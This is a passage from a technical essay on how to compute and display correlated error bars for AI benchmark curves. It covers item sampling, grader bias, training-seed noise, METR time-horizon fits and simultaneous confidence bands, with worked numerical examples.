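The interval for the doubling time also depends on the assumption that growth is exponential. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted all the models in the revised suite together, with one difficulty per task. With exponential growth, the doubling time was 4.3 months (3.7 to 5.1), about the same as METR's 131 days. But three other growth curves fitted the data equally well, including one that speeds up and one that levels off. The exponential curve is projected to reach a one-working-month horizon in September 2028 on average, and the quadratic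 curve is projected to reach it in November 2027. Moss adds that all the intervals are too narrow, because the analysis treats the human times as known.

### Running out of long tasks

Recent models have made the intervals wider again. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the model solves most of the suite, so few tasks remain to show where its limit lies. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Presenting the shared error better, as the METR researcher had suggested in April, would not help with this problem.

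METR's update of November 20, 2026 introduced a new set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse where the work required judgement. For example, when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

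Longer tasks should narrow the intervals of the newest models, but they will do little for the old ones. GPT-4 would fail nearly all of them, so they carry almost no information about its horizon. As the range of tasks grows, the oldest and newest models share fewer informative tasks, so less of their error can cancel when a reader compares them. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that difficulty may not keep rising steadily with human time beyond the range of the old suite. Another flat stretch, where difficulty barely rises as tasks get longer, would make horizons jump without a matching gain in ability.

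## When does sharing test items break the method's assumptions?

A component plot whose covariance matrix comes from item results cannot show how the curve would change with a different kind of item. METR's bootstrap has the same weakness. The plot also depends on several other assumptions, some of which fail on ordinary benchmarks.

### Other items, or only these

The matrix V describes how the scores would vary if the benchmark's makers had drawn different items, so it is the wrong matrix for a claim about the published items alone. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives an extreme case in which a model always solves half of a benchmark's items and never solves the rest. Every run scores 50%, so the score on these items has no sampling error, but with 500 such items the usual formula still gives a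 standard error of 2.2 percentage points.

When the items are fixed, only answer noise remains. It is independent from point to point, so the covariances are zero and the variance of point j is

$$V_{jj}^{\text{fixed}}=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\hat p_{ij}\,(1-\hat p_{ij})}{K-1}$$

Here p̂ᵢⱼ is the fraction of the K answers to item i that are correct, so the analyst needs at least two answers per item. A component plot for this target has no shared component to hatch.

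In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured how much the correct width of an interval depends on whether it describes performance on the tested problems or on new ones. They ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times each. Treating a model's 495 answers as independent gave an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for these 99. Models either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so repeated answers added little information about other problems. NIST found that some pairs of models differed significantly on the 198 or so questions of a science test, but not when the comparison covered all similar questions.

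Wang thinks the fixed target suits cases such as a driving test with published questions, or a list of important open problems. Ye would also use it to compare two models on one benchmark. Most readers of a benchmark curve draw conclusions about programming or mathematics in general, so V suits them better. Yet some leaderboards print the narrower interval. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at the command line, the published intervals cover only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they don't overlap for 4 of 16 neighbouring pairs of models. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

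### A line that shares the points' errors

Koch's reading rules treat the line as exact. That is reasonable for a forecast fixed in advance, but the line may instead be another model's curve on the same items. An easy draw of items then raises the line as well as the points. If y stands for the points, z for the rival's scores and C for the covariances between them, the residuals have the covariance matrix

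$$V_{y-z}=V_y+V_z-C_{yz}-C_{yz}^{\mathsf T}$$

To get this matrix, the analyst can subtract the rival's result from the model's on each item and apply the earlier formula to the table of differences.

Suppose the rival runs 2 points above all six checkpoints of the earlier example. Every score has a standard error of 2 points, and the errors in any two scores, on the same curve or different curves, have a correlation of 0.6. If we treated the rival's curve as exact, the average gap would be 1.2 standard errors (p ≈ 0.22), and a reader could attribute it to the shared component. But the shared component moves both curves equally, so it cancels in the differences, and the average gap is 2.7 standard errors (p ≈ 0.006). It is best to plot the differences here, with error bars from the matrix above.

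If a line is fitted to the points themselves and its height is free, the fit absorbs any uniform shift, so such a shift can't leave the line above or below all the points. With equal correlations, only the inner bars matter for judging this kind of fit. Even these are slightly too wide, because the fitted line also follows some of the separate errors. A correct straight line fitted to six evenly spaced points would pass through about 4.7 of the six inner bars on average, compared with 4.1 for a correct line fixed in advance.

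### Items chosen by hand or for difficulty

Benchmark makers rarely draw items at random from a defined population. Zhou and colleagues, for example, took the most recent problems from a public website and admit that their sample is "a census of one window rather than a random draw".

The best argument for treating such items as random comes from psychology. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) applies Clark's "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" of 1973 to claims about language models. Clark criticized researchers who tested a few words and drew conclusions about a whole language, using statistics that ignored the choice of words. Leaving item noise out of an error bar makes the same mistake, because it assumes that other items would have given the same result. Miller's population of items is imaginary, but using it includes at least some of the uncertainty from the choice of items in the error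 bar.

However, a selected set of items can differ systematically from the items a reader cares about, and resampling the set won't reveal the difference. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) started with 599 candidate tasks on which leading models scored high, then kept the groups of tasks with the lowest average scores from three models. Filtering like this can also distort comparisons between points on a curve.

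Suppose two equally good models, A and B, each solve 60% of a pool of items, with no noise in their answers. Their results have a correlation of 0.35, the average for the six MMLU-Pro models. If the benchmark's makers keep only the items that A gets wrong, A scores 0% on the finished benchmark and B scores 39%. This gap would be highly significant under the item bootstrap.

Real filters are usually milder. *AGORA* (2026), a test of office work with documents, discarded the tasks that all three models on a panel had solved. Two strong models from outside the panel then solved 92% and 95% of 102 discarded tasks, compared with about 59% and 50% of the retained tasks. *AGORA* concludes that the filter does not favour particular models. The results show that the discarded tasks were easy for strong models in general, but they do not show whether the retained tasks are unusually hard for the panel.

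Running every model on a random sample of discarded items would settle this. In the example, B solves 39% of the retained items and 74% of the discarded ones. Weighting these rates by each group's share of the pool, 40% and 60%, gives the true 60%. Without such data, an analyst can leave the filtering models off the curve, or at least mark them, and limit the claim to items that passed the filter.

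Balancing the sample by subject has the opposite effect on the error bars. Mandujano Reyes chose the 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions so that each subject kept its share of the full test. The mix of subjects therefore couldn't vary by chance, and a bootstrap that lets it vary overstates the error slightly. Resampling items separately within each subject avoids this.

### Scores near the top of a small test

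A model that gets 29 of 30 items right scores 96.7%, with a textbook 95% interval from 90% to 103%. The upper end is impossible, since scores can't exceed 100%, and the lower end is too high. The true distribution of errors is lopsided because the score has much more room to fall than to rise.

Bowyer and colleagues tested several kinds of interval on simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 items. The bootstrap also gave intervals that were too short, even with 10,000 resamples. Two simple alternatives, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval, worked well. The Wilson interval contains every possible true score that a significance test would not reject, using the variance implied by that score. The Bayesian interval is calculated by starting with all true scores equally likely and updating on the results.

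| Method | 95% interval for 29 of 30 |
|---|---|
| Textbook formula | 90.2% to 103.1% |
| Wilson | 83.3% to 99.4% |
| Bayesian | 83.3% to 99.2% |
| Textbook formula on log odds | 79.8% to 99.5% |

The Wilson and Bayesian intervals treat one point at a time, so they provide no covariances. The last row shows a way to keep them. The analyst converts each score p to its log odds, L = ln(p/(1 − p)), and draws the whole plot on that scale:

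$$\operatorname{Cov}(L_i,L_j)\approx\frac{V_{ij}}{p_i(1-p_i)\,p_j(1-p_j)}$$

The correlations and the first principal component stay the same. Converting the ends of the bars back to percentages gives lopsided bars that stay below 100%.

This fails if a model gets all 30 items right. Its log odds are then infinite, its estimated variance is zero, and its correlations with the other points are undefined. Koch's method cannot be used, because its first step divides by the standard errors. For two models tested on the same items, Bowyer and colleagues use a Bayesian model with correlated hidden variables, one for each tested model. On small tests, it gave far more reliable intervals than the alternatives. It could be extended to a whole curve with one variable per point, but it is simpler to leave points with perfect scores out of the component plot.

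### A covariance matrix that depends on the scores

The variance of an observed proportion depends on the true proportion, which the analyst doesn't know. Suppose a model scores 90% on 100 items and a line predicts 80%. The standard error calculated from the observed 90% is 3 points, which puts the score 3.3 standard errors from the line (p ≈ 0.0009). The standard error calculated from the predicted 80% is 4 points, which puts it 2.5 standard errors away (p ≈ 0.01). The second calculation is the right one for testing the line, because a p-value is calculated on the assumption that the line is correct.

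For a curve, the analyst can keep the estimated correlations and replace each standard error with the one calculated from the line's predicted score. This is only an approximation because the scores also limit which correlations are possible, as in the example of checkpoints that never forget a solved item.

Using the matrix at the data can also bias a fitted line. D'Agostini (1994), in *On the use of the covariance matrix to fit correlated data*, considers two measurements of one quantity, 8.0 and 8.5. Each has its own error of 2%, and they share a scale error of 10%, as they might if both came from one badly calibrated instrument. The best-fitting value is 7.87, below both. Unlike the legitimate estimates outside the range of the points described earlier, this one is a mistake. D'Agostini derives it as

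$$\hat k=\frac{\bar x}{1+\dfrac{(x_1-x_2)^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}\,\sigma_f^2}$$

The numerator is the ordinary weighted average, 8.23, and σ_f is the shared scale error, 0.10. The fit behaves as if a common factor could rescale both measurements while their individual errors stayed the same. A factor below 1 brings the measurements closer together, which reduces the misfit.

The bias grows with the number of points. *Probability and Measurement Uncertainty in Physics* gives the factor by which it is expected to multiply the fit to n consistent measurements as 1/(1 + (n − 1)σ_f²). With a 10% scale error (σ_f = 0.1) and 21 points, the fit would be about 17% too low. A shared offset causes no such bias, and taking logarithms turns a scale error into an offset. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the time horizon, so errors that multiply every horizon equally don't cause this bias.

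On a percentage scale, the bias can be upward, as it was for the two equally good models that scored 90% and 96% on separate sets of items. If they had answered the same items and their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the weighted average would rise from 94.2% to 95.2%. The correlation increases the bias by shifting even more weight to the score with the shorter error bar.

D'Agostini prefers to leave a large shared scale error out of the covariance matrix and report it separately. Physicists often fit the scale factor as an extra parameter instead. Ball, Del Debbio and colleagues (2009), in *Fitting Parton Distribution Data with Multiplicative Normalization Uncertainties*, show that this works for one experiment but is still biased when several experiments have separate scale errors. They recompute the whole matrix from the fitted values and refit, much as Lyons and Chapon do with standard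 errors. For the two models, starting from the plain average of 93% gives both scores the same standard error and therefore equal weights, so the fit stays at 93%.

### Too few clusters

Computing the squared Mahalanobis distance requires inverting V, which is possible only if the data contain enough independent units. When items come in clusters, each cluster counts as one unit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) tests for self-interested behaviour with 180 questions, but these are six paraphrases each of 30 basic questions, so Kaplan counts them as 30 units.

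The cluster totals of the residuals add up to zero at every point, so G clusters give at most G − 1 independent patterns of error. If a curve has G or more points, at least one pattern has an estimated variance of zero, and the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse. For example, if the clusters were the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, the matrix would have no inverse for a curve of 14 or more checkpoints.

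Having slightly more clusters than points isn't enough either. Suppose there are six points and 14 clusters of equal size, with normally distributed totals, and the analyst has multiplied the cluster matrix by G/(G − 1) to remove its small-sample bias. The squared distance for a correct line should average 6, but it averages 13, because the inverse exaggerates patterns whose variance came out too small by chance. Hotelling's test, a standard method for estimated matrices, allows for this. It compares

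$$F=\frac{G-N}{N(G-1)}\,D^2$$

with an F distribution on N and G − N degrees of freedom. A distance of 13 then has a p-value of 0.34, instead of the 0.04 that the usual chi-squared calculation gives.

The component plot is misleading here because software can draw it without inverting the covariance matrix, even when there are far too few clusters. With 30 checkpoints and 14 clusters, at least 17 of the 30 eigenvalues are zero, so the median is zero too. NuStatTools' default target would then remove the whole first component, which Koch wanted to avoid. The conditional uncertainties would be undefined because they require the inverse.

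One solution is to plot fewer checkpoints. Another is to test a single quantity, such as the slope. Fourteen clusters are usable for that if the 95% interval extends 2.16 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96. A statistical model with only a few variances to estimate, like the one Mandujano Reyes fitted to MMLU-Pro, also avoids inverting a noisy matrix. But such models can fail without an obvious sign. In one of Mandujano Reyes's simulations, the software estimated the cluster variances as zero, although the clusters were real.

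### Errors that every resampled test repeats

Suppose 5% of a benchmark's items have an incorrect answer key, so correct answers to them are always marked wrong. A perfect model would score 95%. A curve that flattens there looks as if progress has stopped, even though the benchmark can no longer measure progress. The bootstrap varies the number of faulty items from draw to draw, which adds about one percentage point of error on a 500-item test, but it still centres a perfect model's results on 95% instead of 100%.

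Filtering test items for difficulty raises the share of faulty ones. *SABRE* (2026), a method for building tests of models that read images, keeps only items that a chosen model gets wrong. According to its description, some of these will have ambiguous questions or incorrect reference answers. If 5% of the original items are faulty, and the model solves 80% of the sound items and none of the faulty ones, then 21% of the items that pass the filter will be faulty. *SABRE* therefore requires a person to check every item that passes. Item statistics can help direct such checks. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) used them to find many items in science benchmarks that even strong models could not settle, often because the question was too vague.

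A biased grader can change the slope of a curve as well as its height. If an AI grader accepts all correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, true scores of 60% and 80% become 64% and 82%, so a 20-point rise shrinks to 18 points. Resampling the items reuses the same verdicts, so the resulting error bars don't account for this bias.

Messing measured the effect on intervals with matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better. AI judges scored the matches instead of people, and the target was the average over three judges and five prompts. With one judge and one prompt, the 95% intervals had reasonable coverage at 100 matches, but at 2,000 matches they contained the target only 78% of the time, because the extra matches narrowed the interval around the result for that judge and prompt. In Messing's applications to safety and political ideology, standard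 errors that ignored choices such as the judge and prompt were 53–70% too small.

Using several judges shows how much they disagree and averages out part of the error. It cannot reveal a mistake that they all make, and Messing notes that finding the most accurate judge requires outside evidence, such as human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes correcting the scores with a calibration set of answers that people have also graded. In the example above, the correction is

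$$\hat p=\frac{m-q}{1-q}$$

where m is the measured score and q is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts. With m = 0.64 and q = 0.10, this gives back 60%.

The correction adds a shared component because every point uses the same estimate of q. If people have checked 100 wrong answers, q has a standard error of 3 points. An error of that size shifts the corrected score by 1.3 points at 60% and 0.7 points at 80%, in the same direction. The analyst should add the variances and covariance of these shifts to V before drawing the plot, so that the error bars include them.

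Kaplan argues that comparisons over time largely avoid grader bias, because a judge with unchanged biases makes the same errors before and after a change. This is exactly true if the bias is a constant offset. If the grader instead accepts wrong answers at a constant rate, the measured change has the right direction but is too small, as in the example. The rate may also rise, because later models may write more convincing wrong answers. The grader's error would then grow along the curve and look like progress, so the human-graded answers should come from early, middle and late points, with a separate estimate of q for each.

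## When does sharing a training run or seed break the method's assumptions?

A covariance matrix computed from one run's item results leaves out training noise. That is fine for measuring how good that particular model was at each checkpoint, because the effects of chance on its training are part of what is being measured. But the error bars need to include training noise when the claim is about the training recipe, for example that one data mixture beats another or that a larger model of the same kind would score 5 points more.

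### What the points have in common

Points on a curve can share their training history in several ways.

| Design | What two points share | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints of one run | Starting weights and all training up to the earlier checkpoint | The training between the two checkpoints |
| Runs branched from one checkpoint | Everything before the branch | Data or settings after the branch |
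| Separate models with the same seed number | Often the data order; starting weights only if the models have the same shape | The rest of the training |

Within a single run, a poor start can lower the score of every later checkpoint, so the training errors are positively correlated, as item errors are. Branched runs share the random effects of their early training. These effects largely cancel in the difference between two branches' scores but remain in each branch's own score.

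Sharing a seed number guarantees much less. The number only starts a random-number generator, and models of different sizes use its output to fill different sets of weights. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 new language models, with nine seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, and added the five existing models. Only two of the 50 runs stood out by more than two standard deviations in accuracy. These were the 410-million-parameter models with seeds 3 and 4, and both had sudden spikes in training loss. The same seeds did not stand out at the four smaller sizes. An analyst who plots score against model size using "seed 3" throughout therefore has no reason to assume the training errors are equal.

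Even for models of similar size, a common seed removes only part of the noise. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) gave every architecture the same seed so that all saw the same data in the same order. But scores still varied substantially when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights of one architecture changed.

*Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar, 2026) tests whether a model learns a natural language from less text if it first trains on an artificial language of nested brackets. Every setup used the same three seed numbers. For the smallest models, 22 of 48 setups showed a gain with some seeds and a loss with others. If each seed's result were a coin toss, about 36 setups would be mixed, so some of the gains are probably real, but a single run per setup could not have shown which ones.

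### A run cannot reveal its own luck

Item results from this run can estimate only the sum μⱼ + bⱼ, where μⱼ is the recipe's average score at checkpoint j and bⱼ is the run's deviation from that average. If the average were 2 points higher and the deviation 2 points lower, the results would look the same. More items, answers or checkpoints would make the estimate of the sum more precise but wouldn't separate its two parts.

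The six checkpoints from earlier sections have standard errors of 2 points and correlations of 0.6. To see the effect on a component plot, suppose retraining would also move all six scores up or down together, with a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Quantity | From item results alone | With training noise |
|---|---|---|
| Full error bar | 2.0 points | 2.8 points |
| Correlation between any two points | 0.6 | 0.8 |
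| Standard deviation of the shared component | 1.5 points | 2.5 points |
| Inner bar | 1.3 points | 1.3 points |

The plot made from item results has the right inner bars, but its outer bars are too short because they leave out training noise. Training noise is the larger of the two shared errors, with a variance of 4 compared with 2.4 for shared items. For a line 3 points above all six checkpoints, including it raises the p-value from 0.07 in the earlier calculation to 0.25.

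With six separately trained models, the same amount of training noise would be independent from point to point. The correlation would fall to 0.3 and the inner bar would grow to 2.4 points. A plot made from item results would make the inner bars about half as long as they should be.

### Item, answer and training parts

The full covariance matrix for a claim about the recipe is

$$V_{\text{total}}=V_{\text{item}}+V_{\text{answer}}+V_{\text{train}}$$

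One table of item results gives the sum of the first two parts, which is the matrix V used so far. With at least two answers per item, an analyst can split that sum. Estimating the training part requires several complete runs of the same recipe, scored at the same checkpoints on the same items.

The raw spread between such runs overstates the training part, because two retrained models also differ on individual items in ways that would average out over a longer test. For the scores S₁ and S₂ of two runs at one checkpoint, the expected squared gap is

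$$\operatorname{E}\big[(S_1-S_2)^2\big]=2V_{\text{train}}+\mathrm{SE}_{1-2}^2$$

where the last term is the squared standard error of the difference on shared items. Subtracting it from the average squared gap between runs and halving the result gives an estimate of the training variance.

Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. If the training variance were zero, about 5% of the pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level. More than 5% did on NQ, a question-answering test, which is evidence of training noise. Fewer than 5% did on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, so there was no sign of training noise on that test. The counts are rough because each model appears in several pairs. Allen-Zhu also found HellaSwag relatively stable across seeds.

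It is tempting to skip the whole-run comparison and calculate how much each item's result varies between seeds, then average those variances. This fails for the reason Wang gives: a training seed, unlike the randomness in answering, affects many items together. The variance of a score over n items, with Aᵢ as the result on item i, is

$$\operatorname{Var}(S)=\frac{1}{n^2}\Big[\sum_i\operatorname{Var}(A_i)+\sum_{i\neq k}\operatorname{Cov}(A_i,A_k)\Big]$$

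The first sum is enough for answer noise because the covariances are zero. Training noise has nonzero covariances, so the second sum is also needed. That sum has n(n − 1) terms, so even tiny covariances add up.

Suppose answer noise gives 500 items an average variance of 0.15, and each new seed raises or lowers the chance of success on every item by about 2 percentage points. The seed then adds only 0.0004 to each item's variance, less than 0.3%. Averaging the item variances gives a standard error of 1.7 points, but the correct standard error is 2.6. With 5,000 items, these standard errors would be 0.5 and 2.1 points.

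Kirouane and Petrocheilos give examples of how a seed can move many items together. Their three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The weakest run left out the requested answer line on 41% of items, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so a formatting habit probably accounts for much of its loss. In another example, changing one seed shifted the model's default guess, which cut its success on logic problems whose answer was "true" from 84.7% to 17.3% but did not affect problems with other answers.

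Answers to individual items can also change between seeds while the total score stays almost the same. The models that van der Wal and colleagues trained had mostly similar accuracy across seeds but often chose different answers. On two science tests, their agreement was about 0.5, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical answers. The number of answers that change between seeds is therefore a poor guide to training noise in the score.

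### How large is training noise?

Allen-Zhu trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model eight times on 100 billion tokens (pieces of text), using a different seed each time. Scores differed by up to 4 points on LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage), 3 points on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and 9 points on FDA (extracting facts from documents). Eight normally distributed scores span about 2.8 standard deviations on average, so these ranges suggest standard deviations of roughly 1.4, 1.1 and 3.2 points.

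Scores from Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three fine-tuning runs had a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They put the sampling error from their 1,000 items at ±3.4 points and call training variance "roughly twice as large", without showing the calculation. If ±3.4 is a 95% interval, the standard error from item sampling is 1.7 points. The training standard deviation is then about 2.5 times as large as that standard error, and the training variance is more than six times the sampling variance.

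Three runs are too few to establish that ratio. The paper's 95% interval for the training standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Even the lower end exceeds 1.7, but the interval relies on scores being normally distributed. Two runs near 76 and one near 69 look more like an occasional failure than a normal spread. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per version, and detecting a 3.2-point effect would take about 40.

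### Three endings to the same run

Branching takes much less compute than full retraining. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) finished training a 1.6-billion-parameter model three times from the 90% point, each time on a separate set of data. The average scores over ten tests were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1. They took this as evidence that their single-run experiments have low variance.

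By the law of total variance, the variance between full runs is the variance caused by everything before the branch plus the average variance that arises after it. The variance among the three endings estimates only the second part. The endings share the starting weights and the first 90% of the data, so a poor start or an early loss spike would affect all three alike. The late data also has less influence because the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, had fallen to about 12% of its peak by the branching point in Gao and colleagues' schedule.

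The endings differed more on individual tests, with standard deviations of up to 0.9 points. These differences cancel in an average over ten tests unless something moves many tests together, as a bad start could. Branching is therefore most likely to understate the noise in the average.

Three scores are also too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. If the scores are normally distributed, a measured standard deviation of 0.1 is compatible with a true one of about 0.6, even for the endings alone. The paper's new training method beat standard training by 1.0 point, which would be about seven standard errors if full runs had a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 1.2 if it were 0.6. The paper's better evidence is that the method also helped at other model sizes and with other training data.

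### What averaging checkpoints removes

Developers often smooth a curve by averaging neighbouring checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues tested whether this helps when small models trained on different datasets are used to predict which dataset will produce the better large model. Averaging the final checkpoints of both the small and the large models raised the share of correct predictions from 68.9% to 71.3%, using the average score over 30 tasks. They note that averaging checkpoints reduces only one of many sources of noise.

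Suppose the noise in each checkpoint is independent, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and all checkpoints in a run share a deviation with a standard deviation of 2 points. One checkpoint then has a training and answering error of 2.5 points, and the average of ten has an error of 2.1. The smoothed curve looks far steadier, although most of the error remains. Overlapping averages also create new correlations. If each plotted point averages five checkpoints and shares four of them with its neighbour, the remaining checkpoint noise in the two points has a correlation of 0.8.

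Heineman and colleagues also trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. They averaged each run's final checkpoints to keep checkpoint noise from inflating the differences between runs. Benchmarks with more checkpoint noise also had more noise between runs (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order), so they use checkpoint noise as a substitute that takes less compute to measure. This works for ranking benchmarks by how noisy they are, but it doesn't give the length of an error bar, because the correlation would be just as high if the noise between runs were always three times the noise between checkpoints.

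### Three seeds give at most two components

With several full runs, an analyst can compute a covariance matrix from the differences between each run's curve and the average curve. As with clusters of items, M runs contain at most M − 1 independent patterns. With three seeds, at most two components have any variance, so the first must account for at least half of the estimated total, whatever its true share.

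If the training errors at ten points are independent, every component has a true share of 10% of the variance. With three seeds, however, the first component of the estimated correlation matrix would have a share of about 64% on average. A plot would show prominent hatching for a pattern due only to chance. Under its default half-of-the-variance rule, NuStatTools would always stop after one component.

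| Seeds | Smallest possible share of the first component | 95% interval for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 25% | 0.60 to 2.9 |
| 8 | 14% | 0.66 to 2.0 |
| 10 | 11% | 0.69 to 1.8 |

The shares apply to curves with at least as many points as seeds, and the intervals assume normally distributed errors. Adding the item matrix makes the total matrix invertible, but it doesn't make the training pattern any more reliable.

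### Patterns that change with the sample

Adding seeds removes the rank limit long before it makes the first component stable. When the two largest eigenvalues are close, a small change in the data can swap their order. Friesecke, Braune and colleagues give an example in *Uncertainty-Aware PCA Revisited* with three points in a plane. Two are fixed, one unit above and one unit below the origin. The third lies on the horizontal axis at a random distance from the origin, with a variance of 3.5. The covariance matrix averaged over all positions has a horizontal first component, but in about 65% of draws the third point lands close enough to the origin that the first component is vertical.

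For normal errors, a standard approximation gives the typical amount of the second pattern that leaks into the estimated first one:

$$\frac{1}{\lambda_1-\lambda_2}\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_1\lambda_2}{m}}$$

Here m is the number of independent units minus one. In the earlier example of five checkpoints that never forget a solved item, the eigenvalues were 3.17 for the joint shift and 0.95 for the tilt. With 500 items, the leakage is about 0.03, which is harmless. If training noise had the same eigenvalues and the analyst had ten seeds, the leakage would be about 0.26. The first checkpoint could then appear to move more than twice as much as the last, even though they actually move equally.

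Friesecke and colleagues recommend recomputing the components for many simulated draws. A simple version for benchmark curves is to leave out one seed at a time and redraw the plot each time. If the hatching changes sides or moves to other points, the plot should not present the hatching as a finding.

More seeds are the direct remedy, but an expensive one: the 20 repeated runs of Heineman and colleagues took 23,000 GPU hours. An alternative is to pool the deviations from several recipes. If yᵣₛ is the curve for recipe r and seed s, ȳᵣ is the recipe's average curve and Mᵣ is its number of seeds, then

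$$\hat V_{\text{pooled}}=\frac{\sum_r\sum_s(\mathbf y_{rs}-\bar{\mathbf y}_r)(\mathbf y_{rs}-\bar{\mathbf y}_r)^{\mathsf T}}{\sum_r(M_r-1)}$$

Pooling ten recipes with three seeds each narrows the interval for the standard deviation to between 0.77 and 1.4 times the estimate. Like the raw spread between runs, the pooled matrix includes some answer noise and item-specific differences, which the analyst should subtract. Pooling also assumes that all recipes are equally noisy. This may not hold across model sizes, since both outliers in the runs by van der Wal and colleagues were at the largest size.

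A simple assumed structure needs even less data, because the analyst estimates one number instead of a whole matrix. For one run, the analyst can assume that training shifts every point by the same amount, with standard deviation τ, and add τ² to every entry of V. For separately trained models, τ² goes only on the diagonal. Estimating τ for a single-run curve still takes repeated runs, because extra checkpoints repeat the same shift. The shift also cannot be equal from the start of training, when every model is guessing. In the runs of van der Wal and colleagues, models started to give non-random answers around step 1,000 of 143,000.

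Without repeated runs, an analyst can still calculate how large τ would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose two separately trained models differ by 4 points and the standard error of the difference on shared items is 1.8, so the gap is significant at the 5% level. Independent training noise with a standard deviation of τ = 0.7 points in each model would make the gap non-significant. That is less than the standard deviations implied by Allen-Zhu's eight seeds on LAMBADA, BoolQ and FDA.

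## Which other displays show correlated uncertainty?

Readers of a benchmark curve may want to know whether one score is right, whether the difference between two scores is real, where the whole true curve lies, or whether a particular shape fits the points. No single display works well for all four questions. Economists have the same problem with charts of how an effect changes over time. In *Inference for Local Projections*, Inoue, Jordà and Kuersteiner (2024) recommend one method for showing the precision of single estimates, another for showing the course of the whole path, and a third for testing whether there is any effect. Ordinary error bars show only the precision of single estimates.

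### A band for the whole curve

If each error bar has a 95% chance of containing its true score, the chance that all of them do is lower. For the six checkpoints from earlier sections, with standard errors of 2 points and correlations of 0.6, it is about 81%. With independent errors it would be 74%. A simultaneous band restores the 95% by lengthening every bar by the same factor. The sup-t band uses the smallest factor that works, which an analyst finds by simulation:

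1. Draw one error for every point from a normal distribution with covariance matrix V.
2. Divide each error by its point's standard error and keep the largest result, ignoring signs.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and find the value c that 95% of these maxima do not exceed.
4. Draw the band from c standard errors below each score to c standard errors above it.

The first step uses the correlations. When errors are positively correlated, a draw with one large error tends to have several, so fewer draws contain a large error and c is smaller. *Simultaneous Confidence Bands* (Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller, 2017) compares this band with older ones that have the same form but a different multiplier. The 95% multipliers for the six checkpoints are as follows.

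| Band | Multiplier | Half-width in points |
|---|---|---|
| Separate 95% bars | 1.96 | 3.9 |
| Sup-t | 2.53 | 5.1 |
| Šidák (exact for independent errors) | 2.63 | 5.3 |
| Bonferroni (divides the 5% equally among the points) | 2.64 | 5.3 |
| Projection of the joint test | 3.55 | 7.1 |

The sup-t band is only slightly narrower than the Bonferroni band here, but the difference is larger when correlations are stronger. In Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller's main application, the response of economic output to a change in monetary policy, the sup-t band was about 35% narrower. They also show that the sup-t band is, in a precise sense, the safest choice for an analyst who does not know which parts of the curve readers will care about.

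The joint bootstrap can replace the normal distribution. The analyst cuts the same percentage of simulated scores from the top and bottom at every point, and adjusts that percentage until 95% of the simulated curves lie entirely inside the remaining range. The resulting band can be lopsided and never goes above 100%, which suits scores near the top of the scale. On very small tests, though, the band tends to be too narrow, as other bootstrap intervals do.

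Inoue and colleagues propose a significance band for checking a prediction. They draw it around zero instead of around the estimates and compute its width assuming there is no effect, so a single estimate outside the band is enough to reject that assumption. On a benchmark curve, the band could surround a forecast line, with standard errors computed from the forecast scores. The forecast scores also give the right variance for testing a line, as the earlier example of a 90% score and an 80% prediction showed.

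### A precedent from machine learning

Machine-learning researchers already have simultaneous bands for tuning curves, which plot the best score found so far against the number of settings tried for hyperparameters such as learning rate and batch size. Lourie, Cho and He (2023) found in *Show Your Work with Confidence* that tuning curves without bands can mislead. Two samples of 25 settings each led to opposite conclusions about whether one type of text classifier ever overtook another.

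Their method exploits a formula that links all the points. If F(y) is the probability that one random setting scores at most y, the probability that the best of k settings scores at most y is

$$F_k(y)=F(y)^k$$

The median result for the best of ten settings is the score that 93% of single settings fall below, because 0.93 to the tenth power is about one half. A simultaneous band for F, the cumulative distribution of single-setting scores, converts directly into a band for the whole tuning curve. The band for the median curve has exactly the stated coverage if scores vary continuously, whereas the bootstrap bands that Lourie and colleagues tested missed their target coverage.

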